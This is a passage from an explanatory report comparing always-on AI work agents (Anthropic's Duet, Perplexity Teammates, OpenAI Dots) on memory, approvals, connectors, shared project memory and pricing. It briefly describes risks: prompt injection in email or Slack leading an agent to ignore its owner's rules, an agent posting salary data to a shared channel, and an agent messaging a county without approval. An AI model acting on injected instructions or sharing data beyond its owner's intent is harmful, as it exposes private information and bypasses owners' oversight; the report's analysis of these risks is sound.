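|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 1 hour | 50% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 hours | 75% | 25% |

The real odds are somewhat worse, because the user also needs time to see Duet's alert and respond.

More frequent checks would help, but they would use up the user's allowance faster, as Anthropic explained according to EconoTimes. The checks share this allowance with the user's ordinary Claude conversations. If each check takes the same amount of AI work, hourly checks use four times as much as checks every four hours. Alternatively, an incoming message could start the agent, as in the example of the overnight bug report. Users with short deadlines should keep their normal email notifications on.

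The interval doesn't limit how long Duet can work. If the café owner asks for a sales forecast at 12:05, Duet doesn't have to wait until 4 p.m. to begin, and it keeps working after she puts her phone away. A large forecast might take three hours. It's unclear whether Duet also checks the inbox during that time. If it doesn't, it could go those three hours without seeing the candidate's email.

### What Duet remembers

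Duet starts with its user's existing memory from the Claude app, their connected apps and their skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. Someone who has used Claude for a year shouldn't have to explain their business again, but a new subscriber starts with much less.

Anthropic changed how this memory works twice in the summer before the launch. On July 10 it replaced a daily summary with separate entries, sorted by category, that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since August 25, users have been able to open a list of topics in their settings that shows everything Claude remembers, and to edit or delete any item. Claude leaves subjects such as health and beliefs out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them.

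Those August controls covered chat and Cowork, two months before Duet existed. Because Duet uses the same memory, editing that memory should affect Duet too, but Anthropic's release notes don't confirm this or describe separate controls for Duet. The setting for sensitive subjects applies only to what Claude stores. If an employee emails the café owner about a medical leave, Duet can presumably still read the email during a check.

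Duet also keeps its whole history with the user in one thread. In the sample, the user goes from a health permit to an investor presentation without opening a new chat or repeating anything. But the thread will eventually outgrow the model's context window. Since November 2025, ordinary Claude chats have summarized earlier messages when a chat nears the limit. Duet probably does something similar, so a detail from the spring could be missing by autumn unless Claude had saved it as a memory.

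The thread also complicates deletion. Suppose the owner mentions a plan to close one of the cafés, then changes her mind and deletes the entry about it from Claude's memory. Her original message may still be in the thread, where Duet could find it again.

### A browser the user can't watch

Anthropic has disclosed much less about Duet's working environment than OpenAI has about a dot's. Duet seems to have a browser, since Dotson says Duet can't currently show its browser to the user. Anthropic also says Duet's defenses against prompt injection come from the company's research on browser use. In the sample, Duet fills in a county permit form, which would often require a browser because few county offices offer a plugin.

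It's less clear whether Duet has a full cloud computer, with a desktop and files that last from one task to the next. This would affect, for example, whether a half-finished spreadsheet is still there the next day. Duet needs somewhere to run code if it's going to build web apps, and that is unlikely to be the user's phone. Anthropic already runs Cowork's sessions remotely, so Duet may well use the same system, but Anthropic has not confirmed this in its release notes.

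Duet's hidden browser is a disadvantage compared with Dots, whose owners can watch their agents work. A Duet user has to rely on Duet's messages and the finished work. That may be enough for a sales forecast, since the user can check the numbers. A form on a government website is harder to check, because the user may see only Duet's report that it has filled everything in.

Anthropic offers Duet as a phone app and on the web, so files stored only on a laptop are probably out of its reach.

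### More than 6,000 connectors and plugins

Anthropic advertises that Duet works with "more than 6,000 connectors and plugins," but the number of apps may be lower. In Anthropic's catalog, a connector links to an outside service, and a plugin can also add ready-made instructions. The Salesforce plugin, for instance, comes with 37 skills for salespeople. The total may count an app more than once if it has both a connector and a plugin, or several plugins from different developers.

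The figure can also undercount apps, because a single connector, such as the one for Microsoft 365, can cover email, calendars and two file storage services. So Anthropic's 6,000 and OpenAI's 4,000 don't establish that Duet reaches 50% more apps than a dot does.

For most small businesses, it matters more whether the list includes a few particular services. Anthropic shows 15 of them on the product page, including Gmail, Slack, Shopify, QuickBooks, Docusign and the payroll service Gusto. What Duet can do varies by service, as it does with dots. When Anthropic expanded the Microsoft 365 connector in July, Claude gained the ability to send email and change calendar events, but could still only read messages in Microsoft Teams. Company administrators had to approve the new abilities before employees could use them.

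### Reading Slack and answering in Slack

The user talks to Duet in its own app or on Claude's website, by text or voice according to Dotson. Slack is among the 15, and connecting it lets Duet read the user's messages and perhaps draft replies, but it doesn't let colleagues talk to Duet there.

Colleagues who want to give Claude work in a Slack channel need Claude Tag, a shared agent that comes with Anthropic's plans for organizations. Duet's preview is for individual subscribers. In November, Anthropic also began testing a separate product for organizations only, Claude Meetings, which adds Claude to a Google Meet call as a visible participant.

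Only the user sees Duet's replies, so Duet can't reveal private information by answering in a shared channel, as a dot might. It can still reveal private information in the messages it writes to other people.

Colleagues can influence Duet even though they can't address it. If one of them writes in Slack that the investor meeting has moved to Wednesday, Duet may read the message at its next check and change its plans. This is useful when the message is true, but an outsider in a shared channel could also post a prompt injection, so the Slack connection deserves as much caution as an email inbox.

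### Four actions that need approval

Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, according to BriefTea's summary of a report by the news site MacRumors. Asking first is sensible because a mistake in any of these actions can be hard or impossible to undo.

In Anthropic's sample, when the county permit is ready, Duet presents the $640 fee and asks the owner to approve it in Link, a payment service owned by Stripe. The request expires in eight minutes, so an owner in a meeting would probably need a new one later. If Link itself enforces the approval, this gives some protection against prompt injection, because Duet couldn't release the money without the owner's approval even if it followed a hidden instruction.

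In the email example, the owner tells Duet to send the presentation to Elena, one of the investors. Duet drafts the email, adds a link to the company's data room (a shared folder of confidential documents for investors), and asks whether to send it. The owner hadn't mentioned the data room in that request. She may well want Elena to have the link, but if Duet had treated her request as permission to send the draft, she would have learned about the addition afterwards.

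Other steps in the sample are harder to classify. After the fee is paid, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7, but the owner never approves a message about this. Perhaps the permit form asked for preferred dates. If Duet instead wrote to the county separately, that would seem to be the kind of message it should ask about. Users will often meet similar cases, because a calendar invitation is also a message and giving someone access to a folder can reveal as much as an email.

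For actions in general, Anthropic relies on an automatic check called the auto mode classifier, which it also uses in Claude Code. The classifier serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's auto-review. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026), an audit by a machine-run website, objects that Anthropic doesn't explain where the user's approval ends and the classifier takes over. An automated audit is weak evidence by itself, but the inspection request shows that the objection has some merit.

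Anthropic says the classifier is meant to stop Claude from taking steps the user didn't ask for. Such steps are easier to identify in Claude Code, where a programmer has usually requested something specific. Much of Duet's work is proactive, so there may be no request to compare an action with. If Duet decides on its own to reorganize the data room before Thursday's meeting, the classifier has to infer whether the owner would want that.

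A second classifier, new with Duet, checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. The classifier and safety instructions for the model are together supposed to make Duet refuse any request to share the most sensitive kind. These safeguards should help most with information that is recognizably secret in any context. They can't be relied on to let Elena see the café chain's revenue but not the owner's doubts about the Chicago manager, so the owner still has to read the draft.

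Duet never directly sees the user's passwords or sign-in tokens, the codes that keep an app connected to an account. Like dots, it could still misuse an account it already has access to. Anthropic had its own testers and an outside security firm attack Duet, and pays researchers who report flaws.

### The limits Anthropic admits

Anthropic calls Duet an early version, and Dotson reports three weaknesses besides the hidden browser. Duet can misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent, and it gives less priority to personal errands such as booking tickets because Anthropic designed it around work.

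The last of these is the least serious, because someone who mainly wants help with travel and shopping can choose Muse or a dot instead, and a Duet user who forgets about it will probably lose only some time.

A misread thread is more serious because the mistake can survive the approval step. Suppose the customer with the $410,000 renewal first asks for 60 days to pay and then, four emails later, accepts 45. If Duet misses the later email, its summary and draft reply will both give the term as 60 days. Because the two match, the owner may approve the draft. To catch the error, she would have to read the original thread, which takes most of the time Duet was supposed to save. Checking is probably worthwhile for a contract of that size, but not for a lunch invitation.

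Duet can misjudge urgency in two ways. If it sends too many alerts, the user will notice and can tell it to stop. If it wrongly decides that an email can wait, it sends nothing, which looks the same to the user as a quiet day. Its approval step doesn't help, since Duet hasn't proposed an action. For the first few weeks, new users could compare the morning brief with their inbox, looking especially for what Duet left out.

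## Perplexity Teammates: agents with assigned roles that share projects (November 4, 2026)

Perplexity launched Teammates on November 4, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic opened the preview of Duet. A Teammate is an always-on agent with one continuing job, such as sorting bug reports or following a market, and a user can assign several to the same project. The café owner in Anthropic's sample conversation, who brings permits, investors and refunds to a single assistant, could give each of these jobs to a different Teammate.

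Teammates use Perplexity Computer, which the company released in February. According to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity lancia i Teammates*, Computer handles individual tasks, while Perplexity intends Teammates for large, long-running jobs. Teammates were available only on the web at first, and reached iPhones and then the Mac app within ten days.

Nearly everything known about how Teammates work comes from Perplexity's documentation, mostly through journalists' summaries. When the Mac version came out on November 14, IT之家's *实现“躺平式办公”* (2026) cautioned Chinese readers that the capabilities were official claims without independent test results.

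### Role, brief and rules

According to Kanchwala's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, which draws on Perplexity's product page, an owner can give each Teammate a role (such as customer support), a standing brief that sets out the work, and rules for when it should stop and ask the owner.

Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Perplexity's own release notes, which include a brief for customer support. Under the brief, the Teammate drafts a reply to every new support email, using the company's policies and the customer's order history. The brief ends with "Check with me before any refund."

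That sentence doesn't cover a Teammate that offers a customer a free replacement or a 50% discount, though either may cost the company as much as a refund. "Check with me before you promise anything worth more than $20" covers refunds, replacements and discounts. Duet comes with its own list of actions that need approval, which is less work for the user, but a Teammate's owner can write rules that fit the business.

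Cross (2026) gives two more examples in *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly*. The Teammate has to get sign-off on a proposed fix and ask for help if it can't isolate a problem within 15 minutes. (Cross's article is less reliable than the others, since it still lists the AI models that Computer used in February.) The time limit is useful even when there is no danger, because a stuck agent could otherwise spend a whole night, and a lot of the owner's credits, on a problem that a person could solve by answering one question.

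It's unclear how strictly the rules bind a Teammate. If software outside the model enforces them, the Teammate can't issue a refund until the owner answers. If the model only reads them along with the rest of its input, it could misunderstand a rule, or a prompt injection in a customer's email could lead it to ignore one. Some enforcement may come from Automations, a feature Perplexity added to Computer in October that Teammates also use. An automation starts work at a set time or when something happens in a connected app, and can pause for review before a consequential action. Perplexity doesn't explain in its release notes which actions count as consequential.

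Perplexity's other sample briefs need different triggers. In one, a Teammate checks email and calendar every morning and prepares draft replies and meeting notes, so a timer is enough. In another, it tracks two competitors and flags important changes right away. But a competitor's website doesn't send an alert when a price changes, so the Teammate may not find out until its next check, as happens with Duet.

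According to Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, the owner connects a service such as Gmail or Slack by asking for it in the chat, approving the permissions, and telling the Teammate what to watch. A Perplexity plugin can combine a connection with skills, and users can import plugins from public GitHub repositories. It's worth reading an imported plugin first, because a stranger may have written the instructions the agent will follow overnight.

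### How a Teammate splits a large goal

A Teammate splits a broad goal into tasks much as Computer does, using sub-agents for those that can run at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own computer and handles its task from start to finish. The system then collects and checks the results. A Teammate adds a stage after delivery, in which it can keep monitoring the project and update the work when something changes.

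The separate computers matter for one use in Perplexity's documentation, in which a Teammate improves software by testing several approaches in parallel and reporting the measured results. Suppose a web page takes 2.4 seconds to load. One sub-agent compresses the images, another stores frequent database answers for reuse, and a third removes unneeded code, giving load times of 2.1, 1.5 and 2.3 seconds respectively. Because each sub-agent works on its own copy of the page on a separate computer, the Teammate can tell how much each change helped. On a shared computer, the changes would get mixed together and the tests would slow one another down.

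The Teammate still can't add up the savings. The changes save 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 seconds separately, which would suggest a combined load time of 1.1 seconds. But the savings may overlap, for example if the stored answers make some of the removed code irrelevant. The Teammate has to combine the changes and measure again, and this step can't run in parallel with the others.

This result is easy to check because it includes a number to check against, which market research often lacks. If a sub-agent reports that a competitor has 40 employees because it read an old web page, a reviewing agent will find nothing wrong with the sentence. To catch the error, it would have to repeat the search, and it might find the same old page. The built-in check is probably more trustworthy for software than for research, where owners can ask for a link and a date with every figure.

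### From an alert to a pull request

Perplexity's documentation also describes investigating an issue across GitHub, Linear and Datadog. Engineers use Linear to track tasks and reported faults, and Datadog to monitor software while customers are using it. Kanchwala's list of Perplexity's sample roles includes an on-call engineer who investigates alerts and opens requests for fixes, which fits the same job. Neither account gives the individual steps, so the following run is a reconstruction with invented figures.

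At 2:10 p.m. Datadog reports that 4% of payments in an online shop are failing, up from the usual 0.2%. The alert starts the Teammate, which sends out three sub-agents:

- In Datadog, one finds that the failures began at 1:52 p.m. and that nearly all of them involve orders in Japanese yen.
- In GitHub, another finds that a change to the way the shop formats prices went live at 1:50.
- In Linear, another finds the task behind that change. A customer had complained about prices such as "$12.5", so the team decided to show two decimal places everywhere.

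The yen has no cents, and the payment company rejects an amount like ¥1,200.00. The Teammate needs all three services to find the cause and choose a good fix. Datadog shows the time and pattern of the failures, but not their cause. Adding GitHub would let the Teammate identify the faulty change and propose undoing it, which would stop the failures but also bring back dollar amounts like "$12.5". Only the Linear task gives the purpose of the change, which the Teammate needs to reach the better fix of keeping two decimals for dollars and using none for yen.

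Splitting the work also affects when the Teammate has to interrupt someone. If each search takes 8 minutes, a single agent needs 24 minutes to run three. That exceeds the 15-minute limit in Cross's example, so the agent has to call an engineer partway through. Three sub-agents searching at the same time finish in 8 minutes, which leaves 7 to combine the findings.

The Teammate then writes the fix, adds a test with an order in yen, and opens a pull request. Sugue lists pull requests and configuration changes among the work a Teammate can submit for review. An engineer decides whether to accept the fix, and payments keep failing in the meantime. If the shop takes 600 orders an hour and the engineer needs 40 minutes to get to a screen, about 15 more payments fail than usual. A small shop may accept these failures so that a person can review code that handles money. A large one might let the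 Teammate undo a recent change by itself and require approval only for new code.

After the engineer accepts the fix, the Teammate can keep watching Datadog. If the failure rate returns to 0.2%, the explanation was probably right. If it falls only to 1%, there is a second cause, and the Teammate can reopen the investigation using its earlier notes.

The most likely mistake in a run like this is blaming a change because of its timing. If two changes had gone live at 1:50, the Teammate could have picked the wrong one and written a convincing account of it. The engineer should check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because a test that passes on both doesn't show that the Teammate found the fault.

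### What each Teammate knows, and what they share

A Teammate draws on information from three places.

| Where the information is | What it includes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The Teammate's own thread | Its conversation with the owner | That Teammate |
| The project | Files, instructions and a shared memory called Brain | Every Teammate in the project |
| Perplexity Computer | The owner's skills, memory and earlier tasks | All of the owner's Teammates |

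Each Teammate has one persistent thread in the sidebar of the Perplexity app, where the owner always returns to the same conversation. Like Duet's thread, one that runs for months will outgrow the model's context window. With the November release, Computer began summarizing the older parts of long conversations in the background, which Perplexity says cuts pauses by 94% and credits used per turn by 7%. Teammates probably benefit too, because they run on Computer.

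If a user mentions in week one that a certain customer must never get automated emails, these summaries may not still include that instruction in week ten. The standing brief and the project's instructions are safer places for it.

The project's Brain updates daily from the project's conversations and files, so nobody has to maintain a summary for the Teammates. But new information can take up to a day to appear there. Suppose the update runs at midnight, and at 10 a.m. on Tuesday the owner tells her marketing Teammate that a product launch has moved from Thursday to the following Monday. The support Teammate won't find the new date in Brain for another 14 hours, and until then it may keep drafting replies that promise Thursday.

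Sugue reports that Teammates can message each other when new information arrives, which can close this gap. This works only if the marketing Teammate recognizes that the support Teammate needs the new date. If the owner edits the project's instructions instead, the date should be available to both.

Shared memory also spreads errors. If a research Teammate mistakes a competitor's yearly price for a monthly one, the wrong figure can enter Brain overnight and turn up in a sales presentation, a pricing proposal and an answer to a customer. Because all three give the same figure, the owner may think it has been confirmed. Researchers have found that AI agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another.

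The third layer means the owner doesn't have to explain everything again, because a Teammate starts with the skills and memory the owner built up in Computer, such as a template for weekly reports or a preference for short emails. Like a dot, it may therefore know private things about its owner while it works in front of colleagues.

This continuity is the main change Perplexity made. AiSeek's *Perplexity’s Teammates brings persistent work agents to its $200-a-month Max plan* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, cites the Taiwanese site TechNews as saying that Computer used temporary sandboxes that vanished at the end of a task, whereas Teammates keep the context of their project. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because Computer already had a memory across sessions. A half-finished spreadsheet or an open login is more likely to have disappeared with the sandbox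 than a fact about the user.

### A separate desktop with shared plugins

Every Teammate has an isolated computer with a desktop and a browser, which it can use for websites that have no plugin, such as a supplier's old ordering page. Cross describes the computer as a virtual machine in the cloud, so the Teammate keeps working after the owner closes the tab. Perplexity Computer runs agents on the user's own device only in some versions, such as a fully local mode for Macs that Perplexity announced alongside Teammates. Kanchwala and Punto Informatico both write that it runs them there, without that qualification.

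Browser sessions and cookies stay on each Teammate's own computer. If the owner signs the purchasing Teammate in to a supplier's site, the marketing Teammate isn't signed in there. This limits the damage from a prompt injection, because a hostile web page that misleads the marketing Teammate can't use the supplier login. But the owner has to sign in again for each Teammate that needs the same site.

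Plugins don't have the same separation. Kanchwala reports that Teammates use the plugins and permissions that the user has installed, so a Teammate's role shouldn't be taken as a limit on what it can access. If an owner has connected Gmail, the Teammates for legal research and ad campaigns may both be able to read the inbox, even though neither role needs it.

Project settings offer a way to narrow this. Teammates inherit their project's settings and the plugins' permissions, and each project has its own panel for managing connectors, skills, sources and instructions. An owner could probably put ad campaigns in one project and legal research in another, and connect only what each needs. The two Teammates would then no longer share files or memory, so this suits unrelated jobs better than a product launch.

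Inherited permissions can also make it unclear who did the work. If a Teammate opens a pull request through its owner's GitHub connection, the pull request may look like the owner's. Claude Tag and specialist dots avoid this problem by using separate accounts.

Perplexity encrypts saved credentials and says Teammates enter them securely. As with dots and Duet, these protections don't prevent misuse of an account once the agent has signed in. It is unclear whether the model has access to a password while entering it.

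The owner can take over a Teammate's desktop and steer the work directly. This is better than Duet's hidden browser and useful for steps that only a person can finish, such as entering a security code a bank has texted to the owner. Takeover works best with a few agents. Four Teammates that each start three sub-agents use 16 computers, which is more than an owner is likely to watch. Perplexity may not let owners open the sub-agents' desktops, since the reports mention takeover only for the Teammates.

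### Colleagues can read the chat and reply in Slack

The owner can see a Teammate's chat and share it, but recipients can only read it, so only the owner can give instructions there. In Slack, however, colleagues can work with the Teammate in any channel it monitors. The Teammate can also follow up with them without involving the owner. For example, if a designer was supposed to deliver a logo on Wednesday, the Teammate can ask her about it on Thursday.

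Duet has no such role in Slack. A Teammate in a busy channel is closer to Claude Tag, except that it belongs to one subscriber and uses that subscriber's access.

This combination can expose private data through an ordinary request. For example, a sales manager's Teammate might monitor a 30-person channel and, like the manager, have access to the salary spreadsheet. A colleague without access asks in the channel for "a quick table of team costs by person." The colleague may mean no harm, and the request sounds like the Teammate's normal work. Unless the Teammate considers who is asking, it will post the salaries to everyone in the channel.

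A person in the manager's position would hesitate. The Teammate has to infer from context that permission to read a file isn't permission to share it, and the reports on Perplexity's documentation don't explain how it decides this. Until Perplexity explains this, it would be safer for owners to assume that anything a Teammate can read may come up in any channel where it can write.

Colleagues may also contradict the owner's instructions. The owner's brief may call for a competitor report every Friday, while a colleague writes in Slack that Monday would be better. The message could be useful information about the team or an attempt to change someone else's agent. For harmless cases like this one, the owner can settle the question with one line in the brief, such as "Colleagues may ask for information but can't change deadlines."

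### Anthropic's model in a competing product

New Teammates and the sub-agents they start use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by default, Sugue reports. Duet runs on the same model, with different software around it. A Teammate's owner can choose another model for it or tell it to use different models for different tasks.

The press mostly treated the three products as rivals. In Kanchwala's headline, Perplexity takes on both Dots and Duet. Mozelli (2026), in *Nova IA da Perplexity assume tarefas contínuas e trabalha com outros agentes*, tells Brazilian readers that Teammates competes with similar products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Punto Informatico describes the market as already crowded, and Cross counts Meta's Muse as another rival.

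This is a fair description of the competition for customers, since few people will want to pay for several assistants that read the same inbox. But Anthropic also supplies one of its competitors. If the café owner cancels her Claude subscription and moves to Perplexity, Anthropic loses her monthly fee but presumably still earns something each time her Teammates use Opus 5.5. Perplexity, in turn, depends on a supplier that is competing for the same customers.

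Perplexity can protect itself by changing suppliers, as it has before. According to *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* (karozieminski, 2026), Perplexity switched Computer's default model from Claude Opus 4.7 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on May 4. In September it added GPT-6 Astra, the model that Dots launched on, as an option for Computer. If Teammates offer the same choice, their owners can use either rival's model.

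A Teammate uses Opus 5.5 for every part of a job unless its owner asks for other models. This default also fits poorly with Perplexity's main argument for its products, that AI models are specializing and a complete job needs several of them. The Decoder called this argument convenient for a company that builds on other providers' models, though not necessarily wrong. Perhaps Perplexity found that one strong model is good enough for most office work, or that results are easier to combine when one model produced them all.

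Mixing models also matters for checking. If Opus 5.5 tends to misread a certain kind of contract, a second agent on Opus 5.5 may well misread it the same way and approve the result. For work with serious consequences, the owner could tell the Teammate to have another company's model review it. Perplexity is better placed to offer this than Anthropic or OpenAI, and it may be a stronger reason to mix models than specialization.

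### Srinivas's forecast of hundreds per person

Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, wrote on X that the company expects organizations to eventually have hundreds of Teammates working for each person. This forecast comes from a company that earns more when its customers run more agents.

In February, Srinivas told Fortune (2026) that Perplexity's staff already used Computer to debug code, analyze metrics and make marketing material, often by phone or through Slack. He compared the result to having "a swarm of agents" at work for him. Those three jobs are close to the roles that Perplexity now suggests for Teammates. So the company has probably seen how one person manages several agents, but managing hundreds would be different.

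If a person has 200 Teammates and each delivers one result a day that takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly the whole working day. The number of pairs that could exchange messages grows faster than the number of Teammates, from 10 pairs among 5 Teammates to 19,900 among 200. Most of those pairs would never need to communicate, but the owner couldn't read even a small share of the messages between those that do.

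The forecast is therefore plausible only if agents also do most of the supervising. A person might deal with five lead Teammates, each responsible for 40 others, and see only what those five pass on. Part of this arrangement already exists, since Teammates can start sub-agents and the system checks their results. But a person could catch an error only after two levels of agents had missed it, and by default all of those agents would use the same model.

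Punto Informatico responded to Srinivas by asking who will give the orders, who will check the work and who will take responsibility when something goes wrong. Lead Teammates could give many of the orders and do much of the checking. They can't be liable for a wrong invoice or a leaked salary list, so the owner or the employer would have to answer for work that nobody there had read.

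## What each costs and who can use it (launch terms and changes to December 2026)

Each company sells its agent only as part of a subscription that also covers other products, so someone who already pays for the right plan gets the agent at no extra charge. The terms changed quickly in the autumn, most of all for Dots. Prices below are in US dollars.

| Product and date | Plans | Lowest monthly price | Where | Devices |
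|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, September 29 | Pro, Business Premium; Enterprise beta | $100 | Selected countries | Computer and phone, with setup on a computer |
| Dots, December 2 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | $20 | Supported countries worldwide | Computer and phone, with setup on either |
| Duet, October 21 | Pro, Max | $20 | United States, by waitlist | iPhone, Android, web |
| Duet, November 25 | Pro, Max, Ultra; Team and Enterprise betas | $20 | Also India, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan | iPhone, Android, web |
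| Teammates, November 4 | Max | $200 | Unclear | Web |
| Teammates, November 14 | Max | $200 | Unclear | Web, iPhone, Mac |

### Dots: from $100 a month to $20

At launch, an individual needed ChatGPT Pro to get a dot. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three versions, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, named after their monthly prices. The $500 version was new that day and was the only one with Ultrafast, a high-speed option for the Astra model. Companies could get dots with Business Premium seats, or through an Enterprise beta that was off by default. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK couldn't use dots.

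On December 2 OpenAI added ChatGPT Plus and the cheaper Business Standard seats, and opened every eligible plan to those European countries. Plus costs $20 a month, and neither Meta's Muse nor Duet had yet reached European consumers, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The rollout to Plus is gradual and limited to adults, and the Free and Go plans are still excluded, according to *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (Thesis9, 2026). A new Plus subscriber might have to wait a while for a dot.

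OpenAI also changed the default for Enterprise customers from off to on, so dots are now available unless the company turns them off. Enterprise use is free through January 13, 2027, and billed after that, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026). If an administrator ignores the change, hundreds of employees could be relying on dots by the time billing starts.

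Pricing is clearer for small firms. In late November, OpenAI listed Business Standard at $20 per seat per month with annual billing, or $25 with monthly billing, and Premium at $100 or $125. Both are for teams of 2 to 200 employees. A two-person firm that wanted dots in September would have needed two Premium seats, which cost $2,400 a year with annual billing. It can now use two Standard seats for $480 a year.

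### How much work a dot can do

For the first month, a dot's work didn't count against its owner's usage allowance. The allowance that replaced this free use resulted from an argument about a different product.

At DevDay, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage included in Pro 200 from October 30 without lowering the price (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). After subscribers objected, Thibault Sottiaux, a product executive at OpenAI, dropped the cut on October 29 and said the company was doubling usage limits for all three Pro versions and Business Premium. In the same post, he said dots would keep "extended limits" for now, counted separately from the owner's other usage. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't published the allowances as numbers.

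Sottiaux also told Pro 200 subscribers that their usage for ChatGPT Work and Codex would "stay the same". For them, the doubling probably cancels the planned halving. Pro 100 subscribers seem to have gained more.

Dots may not keep their separate usage count. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business plans were to move in December to one allowance shared across ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. Quick "instant" chats don't count toward it, and users who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits. It's unclear whether dots share this allowance. If they do, a dot's overnight work would leave its owner with less to use in the morning.

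For the same reason, it's hard to say whether a Plus subscriber should pay more to get a better dot. The Pro plans include more usage of ChatGPT Work and Codex, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more a dot can do on Pro 500 than on Plus. Someone who wants only a dot should start with Plus.

### Duet: a cheap plan and a waitlist

Since its launch, Duet has been available on Claude Pro, Anthropic's cheapest paid plan. Pro cost $20 a month in August 2026, or $200 for a year paid in advance. In November, Max cost $100 a month with no annual option, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and included five times as much usage as Pro. The $100 price is for subscriptions bought on the web, and prices in phone app stores may differ.

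The main obstacle to using Claude Duet is the waitlist, which at first was open only to subscribers in the United States. *Anthropic Brings Its Always-On AI Agent Claude Duet to India* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended the preview to India, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan on November 25. In India, individuals on Pro, Max or Ultra (a larger plan above Max) still have to join the waitlist. Customers on the Team plan for organizations get a public beta, and Enterprise customers get a private one. Anthropic didn't include the expansion in its November release notes, so these terms come from press reports.

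Faisal also reports that Duet runs on its own virtual machine, which Anthropic had not specified at launch, so a phone is enough to use it.

A person who wants Claude only for Duet should probably pay monthly at first, because they could spend several months on the waitlist. The annual plan saves $40 over a full year, but paying monthly costs less for anyone who cancels before the tenth month.

Duet's work counts toward the same usage limits as the subscriber's other work in Claude. Max has a limit for each five-hour period, a weekly limit, and a separate weekly limit for Anthropic's stronger Fable models. A large sales forecast in the morning could use up the five-hour limit and leave the café owner unable to ask Claude anything until the afternoon.

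### Teammates: $200 a month and 10,000 credits

Perplexity Max subscribers can use Teammates, but people on the Free and Pro plans can't. Max costs $200 a month, the same as OpenAI's Pro 200. Perplexity sells Max only to individuals and directs companies to Enterprise Max. It isn't clear whether Enterprise Max includes Teammates.

According to Perplexity's help pages, a Max subscription includes 10,000 credits a month. Computer tasks and some other premium features use credits, while ordinary searches are unlimited. Subscribers can see their balance, set a spending limit and turn on automatic refills. Perplexity offered a free promotional period at launch, so an owner's first weeks may be a poor guide to how many credits the same work needs later.

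If the whole $200 Max subscription fee went towards the 10,000 credits, each credit would cost 2 cents. The true figure is somewhat lower, since the fee also pays for searches and everything else in Max, but 2 cents is good enough for rough estimates. Perplexity doesn't publish a price per task, because the number of credits a task uses depends on its complexity.

### The cheapest year for one person

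The calculation below takes the cheapest plan that includes each agent and ignores taxes, promotions and extra credits.

| Agent | Cheapest year on launch terms | Cheapest year on December terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Pro 100: 12 × $100 = $1,200 | Plus: 12 × $20 = $240 |
| Duet | Claude Pro, paid annually: $200 | Claude Pro, paid annually: $200 |
| Teammates | Max: 12 × $200 = $2,400 | Max: 12 × $200 = $2,400 |

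The Claude Pro price dates from August. The figure for Teammates assumes monthly payments, so a discount for annual billing would lower it.

The price of a dot fell by 80% in nine weeks and is now a tenth of the price of Teammates. For most people outside the five countries in Duet's preview, a dot is the only one of the three agents available for less than $200 a month. An American with no subscription can almost ignore price when choosing between a dot and Duet, because the difference of $40 a year is small compared with the value of the time either agent could save or waste.

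Teammates cost $2,160 a year more than a dot, which is easier to justify for someone who will give several agents steady work than for someone who wants help with an inbox. If the owner's time is worth $50 an hour, Teammates would have to save about 43 more hours a year than a dot, or 50 minutes a week, to cover the difference.

### Why the price of a plan isn't the price of a task

Two people can pay the same $20 for a subscription and get very different amounts of finished work. The subscription buys an allowance, and the agent uses some of it on checks that find nothing, files it has to reread and approaches it abandons.

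More frequent checks leave Duet less of the plan's allowance for tasks, and larger tasks use more of it because they take more steps, as EconoTimes reported in October. Anthropic publishes its limits only as multiples of one another, so this example assumes that Claude Pro allows 5 million tokens a week, each check uses 20,000 and each finished task uses 100,000. Max would then allow 25 million tokens a week.

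| Plan and time between checks | Tokens used by checks each week | Tasks left each week | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, 4 hours | 0.84 million | 41 | 11 cents |
| Pro, 1 hour | 3.36 million | 16 | 29 cents |
| Max, 4 hours | 0.84 million | 241 | 10 cents |
| Max, 1 hour | 3.36 million | 216 | 11 cents |

Hourly checks would use two thirds of the Pro allowance but 13% of the Max allowance. Max costs five times as much as Pro, but after hourly checks it would leave room for more than 13 times as many other tasks.

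On these figures, Max is a bargain only for someone with 216 tasks a week to hand over. A café owner with 15 tasks a week would pay 31 cents for each on Pro and $1.54 on Max. The smallest plan that covers her tasks and the checks would suit her best, and she would need to move up only if she kept reaching the limit.

All Teammates draw on the same credits, so each one that monitors something leaves fewer for the others. Assuming a Teammate checks competitors' websites every hour and uses 5 credits each time, it would need 5 × 24 × 30 = 3,600 credits a month. Three such Teammates would need 10,800, more than the whole monthly allowance, before any of them wrote a report. A daily check would need only 150 credits a month per Teammate, and is probably often enough for prices that change a few times a year.

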